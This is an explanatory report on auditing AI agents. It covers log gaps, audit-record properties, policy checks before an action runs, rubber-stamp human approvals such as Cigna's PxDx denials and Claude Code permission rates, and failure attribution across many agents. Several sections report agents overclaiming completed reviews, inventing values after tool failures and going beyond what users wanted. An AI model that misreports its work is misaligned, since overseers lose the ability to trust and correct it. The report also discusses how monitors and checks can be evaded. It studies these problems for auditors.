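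A log can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. If the rejected calls had been attempts to email a journalist, an auditor reading the log would not have learned of them. Crashes can leave similar gaps, as they did in Shaw's tests.

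Dai and colleagues found the missing calls by keeping a second log outside the harness. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that the harness started and the files that it changed. Software then compared the two logs in both directions. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the software found 64 of 66 planted alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. Readers without the second log noticed far fewer of a similar set of alterations. Panels of three people noticed 37% by majority vote, and the AI reader that was best at telling altered logs from clean ones noticed 49%.

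Dai and colleagues tested five harnesses on coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and they assumed that whoever kept the second log was honest. If that assumption fails, an operator could falsify both logs. As a partial check, they obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. Of the 16 agent frameworks they examined, none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Their second log would show only what the agent did, so an auditor would still need the grants of authority to check whether it was allowed to do it.

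### Why not ask the agent?

Agents usually write a report when they finish a job, and they will answer questions about the job afterwards. But several recent studies have found that these accounts are often wrong, even when the agent had the correct information available.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and explain what they had covered. One task, for example, was to check a billing system for security faults. The files were short enough for each model to take in, and a model got credit for a file if it had seen a single line found only in that file. Even so, in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model missed at least one file entirely. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

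Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the faults that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents told to share the work with subagents opened more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The researchers made the tasks demanding because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones, so the percentages don't apply to all agent work.

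Reports from everyday use contain errors too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In a separate set of disputed claims, most of the errors overstated success. One agent changed some code and reported that this would create the missing database tables. It had made the change, but the code discarded every instruction to create a table.

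*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 programming sessions and identified 16,118 occasions when a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time, although problems overall became less common. The study could count only the errors that developers noticed and complained about. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' accounts of failures, includes 679 in which an agent had misreported its actions. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

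Training may be part of the cause. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that its o3 model had made false claims about its actions because the graders used in training rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do an impossible task. But the later GPT-5.6 models in the file-review tests still gave a misleading account in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

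Some false accounts have a simpler cause, which is a failed tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool fails, agents state a value they never received, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on their instructions. When the tool returns a clear error message, they report the failure honestly. If the retailer's fraud system broke down and returned an empty page, the refund agent might record that no review was open. An explicit error message would make that much less likely, and adding one is far easier than retraining the model.

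If an agent says "I checked for a fraud review", an auditor should treat that as a lead, just like "I read every file", and look for the query in the fraud system. The auditor should also check any admission by an agent that an earlier claim was wrong. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and for 56 of these the records could not establish what had happened. They also built a detector that compares an agent's report with the records of its work. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. But a detector like this can't find a false claim if the harness left the relevant events out of those records.

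### Five questions to ask of a record

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues list five properties that a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an action. Each property corresponds to a question, and a record can fail on any one of them while doing well on the others.

| Dimension | Question | How the record of an email could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent sent an email, but not to whom |
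| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out an earlier attempt that a policy check had blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for the approval that the policy requires |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email, but not the agent or person that asked for it |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Staff can edit it without leaving a trace |

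They also propose ways to measure these properties. For action recoverability, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and another is the average share of necessary details that survive for each recorded action. An agent that logs all 100 of its emails but keeps only one of four necessary details for each would score 100% on the first and 25% on the second. The first measure is difficult to use in practice because the auditor would need a second record, separate from the agent's log, to establish the true number of emails.

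Evidence integrity has four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, a log that only accepts new entries, a hash chain, and signatures. An organisation can raise an old log's level by signing it later, but the signature can only reveal changes made after it was added. If a March log is signed in June, the signature can't show whether anyone changed the log before then.

A policy is decidable only if an auditor can recover every field it requires from the relevant steps taken together (the policy checkability proposition). Formally, F ⊆ R, where F is the set of required fields and R is the set of recoverable fields. The refund with the missing limit is undecidable because the limit is in F but not in R.

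One missing field can make many policies impossible to check. If the firm stops logging recipients, for example, it can no longer check whether the agent emailed only approved clients, stayed within a daily limit for each person or sent each document to the approved address. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it gives anyone designing a log a good reason to list the policies first and then work out which fields they require.

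The proposition is slightly too strict about violations. An auditor needs every required field to show that a refund complied, but may need only one to show that it didn't. For example, a £600 refund breaks a £500 limit whether or not the log includes the result of the fraud check.

Nian and colleagues don't say how high a system should score on each measure, and they haven't fully audited a working system. Their proposition also covers only rules that software can check mechanically. "The email must come from an approved account" is such a rule, but "the email must not reveal who the customer is" requires judgement about the text.

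### How much does checking first slow an agent down?

A system that checks each action before it happens can stop unauthorised ones and record the decision. In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow. An agent was allowed to process refunds under $25, so an $18 refund went through and the system stopped one for $40. The limit was outside the model, so it applied regardless of what the model concluded about the case.

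*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measured the delay that this kind of check can cause. The system intercepts each tool request, searches its contents for signs of attack and tests it against the organisation's policies. It then allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds the decision to a signed, hash-chained log. Over 1,000 consecutive requests on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Language models commonly take between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a customer waiting for a refund would not notice the added delay.

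The timing covers reading the request, sending it to the checking service and back, and applying the rules. Yuan and colleagues don't mention the time needed to save the record so that it survives a crash. In Shaw's system, which saves every decision before answering, saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision under light load. Waiting for a person takes far longer than checking or saving, and AEGIS allows up to five minutes for it.

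AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that its developers assembled. It also flagged six of 500 harmless requests, all ordinary database queries that resembled an attack. Yue Zhao is an author of the AEGIS paper, *Auditable Agents* and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, so the method and the evidence that it is practical come largely from one group.

A more important gap for tracing authority is that AEGIS's log records the requesting agent and its session, but not the whole chain of delegation. If the retailer used AEGIS for the £420 refund, the log would show the payment agent and the amount, but might not show the head of customer service or the limit she set. The retailer would have to attach the mandate and the earlier handoffs to each request.

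AEGIS also can't check requests that bypass it. The retailer could reduce this risk by keeping the payment provider's credential in the checking service, where the agents can't reach it. An agent that avoided the check then couldn't pay. The retailer should still compare the log with the provider's list of refunds, because someone on its staff might have another copy of the credential.

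## When does a human approval count as that person's decision?

Many systems hold an agent's riskier actions until a person approves them. The system records who approved each action and when, but that person may not have considered it at all. This problem arose in American health insurance before companies began using AI agents. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

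### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), uses a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, signed the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. One said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

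Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the refusal letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

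Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and never prevented anyone from receiving care, because reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the list, defended it by saying that reviewing and denying a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves.

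That is a reasonable argument for applying a rule automatically, but it doesn't explain why a doctor should sign the result. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical expertise.

Somebody at Cigna did decide, though. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. An internal presentation estimated that Cigna would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. Whoever approved that change knew the likely consequences, and probably had more influence over the later denials than the doctors who signed them. A denial letter that named the rule and the person responsible for it would have been more informative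 than a doctor's signature.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, saying their insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because, by the patients' own account, doctors were using the system.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's reading of the plan would in effect let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, even if Cigna had discretion to interpret it. He let some of the patients pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law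 on employee benefit plans. At that stage he had to assume their account was true, so he didn't decide whether Cigna's doctors had done no more than push a button.

Much of the ruling went against the patients. Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sent a separate letter for every PxDx denial and that there were no such letters for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed the system's role, but they had no evidence of it. Cigna's account of its own records therefore determined which patients could challenge the process.

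Another patient, Randall Rentsch, said he had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. Cigna argued that he had sued too late. Drozd agreed that two of his claims were too late, but let the claim for breach of duty continue because receiving a letter doesn't establish that someone knew what it revealed. Similarly, an approver may have a document on the screen without having taken it in. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied sending Rentsch the letter. It also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

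Another patient left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remain as named plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides are sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. Under the schedule they proposed, arguments over whether the case can also cover other patients would end in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, so a finding on what the doctors did may be a year away.

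The answer depends on what the retailer's policy required. If it required only that a team leader approve refunds above £500, a one-second click is enough. If it required her to be satisfied that the claim is genuine, she has to consider the claim. The judges in Adams and Pintarich likewise asked who, if anyone, had made the decision behind a signature or a letter. A firm that wants a person's judgement should therefore require it expressly, because otherwise an auditor can check only whether somebody clicked.

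### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Neither article gives the number of requests or the period they cover, so the difference may mean little.

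A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a user who studied every one would approve 97% of them. Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence because the researchers knew which request should be refused. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

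The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would explain part of the decline unless Anthropic assigned the timing at random. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, auto mode, which replaces most of the requests with a classifier, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

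Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger. But a plan is easier to judge than one command among dozens, and approving a plan is probably better evidence that the user thought about the work.

Many users have stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. For the actions that followed, the user's only decision was to choose that setting.

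Auto mode avoids asking for approvals that mean little, but its classifier must then infer what the user authorised. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

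### What an approval on a code change records

Coding agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review, approve and merge into the main code. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, first published August 2026) examines how responsibility works at nine points in this process, from assigning the task to deploying the code. It compares the documentation for four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) with policy documents from seven providers.

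Farrag and Saber conclude that an approval shows that someone entitled to approve did so, but not what that person understood. The providers' terms often make the user responsible for checking the agent's work, but the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected doesn't describe any record that the user did so. The terms also don't specify which step the duty applies to, and five of the nine steps, including review and merging, don't appear in them.

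GitHub's controls show how little a required approval may establish. By default, automated workflows don't run on the Copilot agent's code until someone with the right to change the project clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but they can click without reading it. The audit log keeps a record of each submitted review for 180 days, but doesn't record whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it, so the log can't establish who endorsed the change.

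Sometimes the approver is software. Cursor offers a product that assesses the risk of a change and can approve it if the risk is below a limit that the user has set. The user chose the limit but may never have seen the change, yet Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. GitHub's log has a field that marks an agent's actions, but the documentation doesn't specify whether the mark would appear if Cursor's agent approved a change through a team's shared account. On 1 September GitHub announced that administrators can let its own review agent approve changes. The option is off by default.

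Farrag and Saber studied documents, not what programmers do. They originally made eight claims that the documentation did not address a point, and later readers refuted five of them, so their remaining findings about missing records need some caution. For some idea of practice, they cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 pull requests written by agents and found explicit involvement by a reviewer in 15.4% of the merged ones and no visible interaction in 5.5%. Someone may have read the changes in that 5.5% without leaving a trace, but a later reader cannot tell.

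### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager can have formal authority while a better-informed subordinate has real authority.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate have to choose a project. The manager learns how good the options are with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A manager who knows the options picks their own favourite. A manager who doesn't know them accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the two have enough interests in common. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Therefore:

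manager's choice prevails: E

subordinate's choice prevails: (1 − E)e

no project: (1 − E)(1 − e)

Suppose a team leader must approve an agent's refunds, but she investigates only 5% of them properly and otherwise follows the agent's recommendation. If the agent has enough information to make a recommendation in 90% of cases, its choice determines the outcome in 85.5% of all cases (0.95 × 0.9), and hers does in 5%. She has the same formal authority over every refund, and her name is on all of them.

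Accepting a proposal without checking it is often sensible in this model. Checking takes effort, and a manager who checks everything gives a subordinate less reason to look for good projects. The second drawback presumably matters less for a software agent. A team leader who has tested an agent thoroughly and then follows its advice has decided to rely on it, but she hasn't made a separate decision about each refund. That is a problem only if her employer or the law requires her to.

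*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) addresses a similar gap between documented authority and the authority people exercise in practice. Suppose the retailer's permission system sends large refunds to the head of customer service, who has always asked an experienced supervisor before approving them. If an agent sends her 200 requests a day, she may stop asking. The permission system would show no change, but the supervisor who has the relevant knowledge would no longer be involved.

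Shariff argues that human judgement used to compensate for such gaps, and that agents remove it. The framework includes a score for how far practice differs from the documents, based on decision logs, patterns of contact between staff, and structured interviews. Shariff has not yet tested it on a real organisation. A high score wouldn't make the supervisor the lawful decision-maker, but it would give an investigator reason to question the supervisor as well as the person who clicked.

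### What would show a real decision?

An auditor can't observe what someone was thinking when they approved an action, so the auditor has to look at the conditions of the approval and how that person has handled similar actions. Useful evidence includes the information they had, the time they took, their competence, their power to refuse and their past refusals. A firm that knows what the auditor will look for can stage any of this evidence, though some is harder to stage.

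To judge a claim about a smashed vase, an approver might need the photograph, the order and the customer's earlier claims. The system can record which of these the approver opened. If Cigna's doctors never opened the patients' files, the access records should show it. But people can open a file without reading it, and a firm could make every file open automatically. Requiring a written reason adds little evidence that the approver reviewed the claim, because a language model can write one in seconds. A reason that corrects a mistake in the agent's summary is better evidence, although another model could have found the mistake.

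Review time is better evidence that someone didn't make a decision than that they did. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a page may stay open for ten minutes while the reader is away. A firm could impose a 30-second wait before each approval, but it can't add hours to the working day. An auditor can therefore compare working hours with the total number of decisions, without trusting a timer on the screen. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Working eight hours a day for 40 days on nothing else would have allowed less than ten seconds per claim. This calculation doesn't rule out a decision about a whole batch, such as approving fifty refunds together after confirming that one lorry crashed with all the parcels.

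Competence is easy to document because an auditor can check licences and training. It also matters, since someone without the necessary knowledge can't exercise much judgement however long they take. According to the patients suing Cigna, California law requires a licensed physician who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues. But a firm can use an expert's name without using their expertise, so the fact that Cigna's medical directors were doctors doesn't show that they applied their medical knowledge to a claim.

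An approver also needs to be able to refuse, and the refusal must have some effect. On GitHub, rules that require an approval don't bind administrators by default, so an administrator may be able to merge a change that a reviewer has rejected. Pressure from managers is harder to see in the settings. Cigna gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. If the retailer judges team leaders by refunds approved per hour, they will still be able to refuse but will have good reason not to. The auditor should find out what happened after earlier refusals, including whether someone overruled them and how managers treated the people who refused.

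A record of actual refusals is stronger evidence that a person's power to refuse is real, but the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully that person reviews proposals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong, and two team leaders each review all 1,000 and refuse 30, or 3%. The careful one refuses all 10 wrong refunds and mistakenly refuses 20 good ones. The careless one refuses 30 at random because she has heard that auditors like to see refusals, and she will probably approve all 10 wrong ones.

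To tell them apart, the retailer could plant some false claims, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and count how many each team leader catches. The payment system would have to block any planted refund that got through. Managers could defeat the test by warning staff, so an outsider should choose the cases and the timing. This evidence is the hardest to fake because the team leader has to find the errors. It still shows only how carefully she usually works, not whether she considered a particular refund. An auditor will seldom be able to prove that somebody considered a case, although the auditor can sometimes establish that nobody could have.

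### When the nearest person takes the blame

An approval that involved little judgement can still have serious consequences for the person who gave it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident with an automated system, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the organisations behind it.

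One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors. But automation normally did most of the flying, so they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and it handed them control when the instruments were least reliable. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed that arrangement.

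Farrag and Saber see a similar risk in coding tools. GitHub, for example, records its agent as the author of a change and the person who assigned the task as co-author, but its terms make the user responsible for the output. Farrag and Saber don't claim that anyone has been unfairly blamed as a result. The user in such terms is often a company, so readers can't tell from these documents which employee would be blamed.

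Limited control doesn't always excuse the operator. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to counter their tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

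The evidence used to test whether an approval was genuine can also help divide responsibility more fairly. If the retailer gives a team leader two seconds per refund and penalises her for refusing, its records point to whoever set those terms. If she had the file, enough time and a working refuse button but never looked, they point to her. Someone who knows that the job allows no real review but signs anyway falls between these cases. That person hasn't decided the individual cases, but has chosen to tell others that a review took place and can fairly be held accountable for that.

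## What can be established when records are missing or many agents contributed?

An auditor can check a team leader's approval only against records that still exist. Records often go missing without anyone deleting them. For example, when an employee pastes an agent's answer into an email, the email does not include the separate log of how the agents produced it. If several agents worked on the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which one wrote the sentence that matters.

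### Recovering who wrote what

*Auditable Agents* reports experiments on this problem with a method called implicit execution tracing, which Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of one) from likely candidates. The method gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts those choices. An auditor who holds all the keys can later score each stretch of text against them to see which key fits best.

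In the first test, the researchers removed the agents' names and the boundaries between their contributions, leaving one continuous text by four to six agents. The method assigned 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent. Ordinary language models guessing from the same kind of text got 19–32% right. Older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74–84%, so most of the benefit comes from marking the text at all.

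In the second, harder test, the researchers gave a language model transcripts of failed tasks and asked it which agent had caused the failure and at which step. The model read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved the transcript to narrow the search.

| Search method | What it had to name | Complete transcript | Names removed | Names removed, with tracing |
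|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Agent | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| All at once | Step | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Step by step | Agent | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Step by step | Step | 25.5% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| Halving | Agent | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Halving | Step | 24.0% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

The scores near zero are expected because a transcript without names gives the model none to choose from. Tracing restored some of the lost accuracy, but the model still blamed the wrong agent more than three-quarters of the time. When the researchers instead shuffled or merged the boundaries between messages, tracing improved accuracy in naming agents by 3 to 12 percentage points.

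The method works only if the organisation marks the text as the agents write it, so it can't help with an old document from an unmarked system. It also assumes the agents are honest, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. A payment request with only an order number and an amount would probably be too short to carry the signal.

Even perfect recovery would show only who wrote what. Nian and colleagues say in *Auditable Agents* that recovery can't show whether an action complied with a policy or repair an altered record. If the retailer no longer has a record of the refund limit for that Tuesday, the question of authority can't be settled, even with proof that the assessment agent wrote "refund approved".

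### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the task in the second test. The transcripts came from Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025. *FALAT* (2026) reports that it contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and that human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The agents ran on GPT-4o, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes, so the failures come from a model that is now old.

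The benchmark defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. In the notation of Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, slightly simplified:

i* = min {i : correcting step i would make the run succeed}

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*. This is a claim about what would have happened, but the annotators judged it from the transcript without rerunning the task, and Liao and colleagues' method does the same.

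*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. The decisive mistake came at step 16, when another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison. It became visible at step 19, when the system answered five instead of six.

Their method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, traces suspected errors through that map, and then uses a model to choose the decisive error. With GLM-5.2 as the model, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. In 71.7% of runs, the step it chose was within three steps of the correct one. The simplest of the 2025 methods, which has the model read the whole transcript at once, identified the right agent in 62.5% of runs and the exact step in 17.9% with the same model.

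Deng and colleagues' method also scored highest on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers plant the errors. It found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 runs, and the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs that counted for that measure. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

These results are among the strongest of 2026, but researchers score the benchmark differently, so it is hard to name a best method. Deng and colleagues pool all 184 runs. Liao and colleagues score the benchmark's two parts separately and report beating the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 and 4.40 points.

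The scores for naming the agent also make the methods look better than they are. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because one agent may act many times. With the retailer's three agents, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Knowing where information came from is not enough to find the error either. In an example from Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. Another agent misread the result as Quincy and Honolulu, and the mistake ended up in the answer. A map of the information flow would connect both steps to the failure, though only the second was wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore check how each agent used what it received.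 In tests on four sets of failed runs, adding these checks to the map improved accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 points, while the map alone gave mixed results.

### Why the cause doesn't settle who had authority

An investigator can use a method that is right about half the time to choose where to look first. But even a perfect method would not establish who had authority to decide, which is what a court or auditor asks.

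If a customer breaks a vase at home and an agent is misled by the customer's photograph of it, the agent makes the decisive error but may still be acting within its mandate. If agents refund a deserving customer under a revoked mandate, the payment is unauthorised but the task succeeds, so a method that starts from a failed task would not be applied to it.

The search also covers only the steps in the transcript. If the cause was the £5,000 limit that a technician left in an agent's settings, the method can't identify the technician and will instead identify something an agent did that day, perhaps the handoff at which the payment agent accepted the £900 refund.

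Choosing the earliest error is also a convention. The complaints agent might pass on the wrong order number, and the payment agent might then skip a check that would have caught it. Correcting either step would have prevented the bad payment, but under the benchmark's rule the complaints agent is at fault because its error came first. The retailer may care more about the payment agent's error if that agent's instructions made it responsible for the check.

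### When the decision is spread across many agents

Sometimes there is no single step to find. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes three ways systems of many agents break the usual record-keeping methods.

The first is *decision diffusion*. Most decision records are designed to describe one event, with inputs, a rule and a result, so a single record can't capture the network of smaller decisions that agents make when they divide up a goal.

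*Evidence fragmentation* makes that network hard to reconstruct. Each agent keeps its own notes in its own format, often with no shared reference number to link notes about the same decision. The instructions that explain why an agent was allowed to act may exist only in its working context, which the system discards when the task ends.

*Responsibility ambiguity* remains even if someone collects all the pieces of the record. The coordinating agent is nominally in charge but has little information about how the other agents reach their results, while the agent that carries out the action controls it but may not have information about its purpose.

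The paper rates four kinds of system on whether they produce six types of evidence without extra logging. Systems built from fixed rules produce five, mixtures of rules and machine learning three, machine-learning models with human review one, and multi-agent systems none. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the paper tests no working system. It proposes linking each agent's record to that of the agent that gave it the task, and storing the limits that came with the task. This may help only within one organisation, because a supplier whose agent does part of the work may refuse to provide such records.

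The paper's further claim that nobody can attribute responsibility at all without such linked records goes too far. The outside investigators at OpenAI traced some agents' work back to one coordinator by reading transcripts, although this took six days and required unusual access.

Political theorists and ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about government decisions involving so many officials that nobody seems responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, the removal of hardware safety devices, poor testing and a slow response to injury reports all contributed.

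When many agents contribute, a hierarchy makes it easier to assign responsibility because someone at the top answers for the whole, regardless of who did the work. Agents have no such hierarchy among themselves unless an organisation builds one. But even when three agents each shape a refund, only one mandate may permit it. Because no agent can pass on more authority than it has, a reader who has the mandate and the handoffs can check whether the refund was permitted without deciding how much each agent contributed.

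### An impossibility theorem

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue that beyond a certain level of autonomy, no method of assigning responsibility to individuals can work. They model a group of people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another. Their theorem concerns loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. For example, an agent might recommend refunds, a team leader might correct some of them, and a second agent might use her corrections to update the first agent's instructions.

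Each AI agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* is the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two scores. L is the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops, and n is the number of participants in the smallest loop.

They then set four requirements for a fair division of responsibility:

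- *Attributability*: nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they had no effect on.
- *Foreseeability*: nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome beforehand, knowing what they knew and how they were going to act.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The model also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour partly follows human wishes and is partly autonomous, that participants can foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it, and that the loop settles into a single stable pattern.

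The proof is short. Some outcomes arise only from the loop, so only its n members can be responsible for them. Each member can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − L, which also limits their share. Together the shares can't exceed n(1 − L), but completeness requires them to equal 1. They therefore can't meet all the requirements when:

L > 1 − 1/n

The threshold for a loop of three is about 0.667. In an invented trading firm, L is 0.621, so the shares can add up to 1.137 and responsibility can be fully divided. If L rises to 0.7, the shares can reach only 0.9, and nobody can take the remaining 10% of the responsibility. An invented hospital system scores only 0.175. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran 3,000 simulated networks, but they say these tested whether the model is consistent, not whether it fits real systems.

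### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out tracing authority, because none of its four requirements concerns who had authority. Whether the head of customer service had set a £500 limit, and whether it was still in force at 11.20, are facts about the past that don't depend on how well anyone could predict the agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga say audits can't solve their problem without reducing autonomy. That may be true of dividing up responsibility, but an audit can still establish that a mandate had expired.

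The threshold is also high, since L exceeds 0.667 only if every AI agent in these loops takes more than two-thirds of its actions outside what its supervisor would approve. If what supervisors would approve roughly matches the agents' mandate, an investigator would usually find that the agents had acted without authority.

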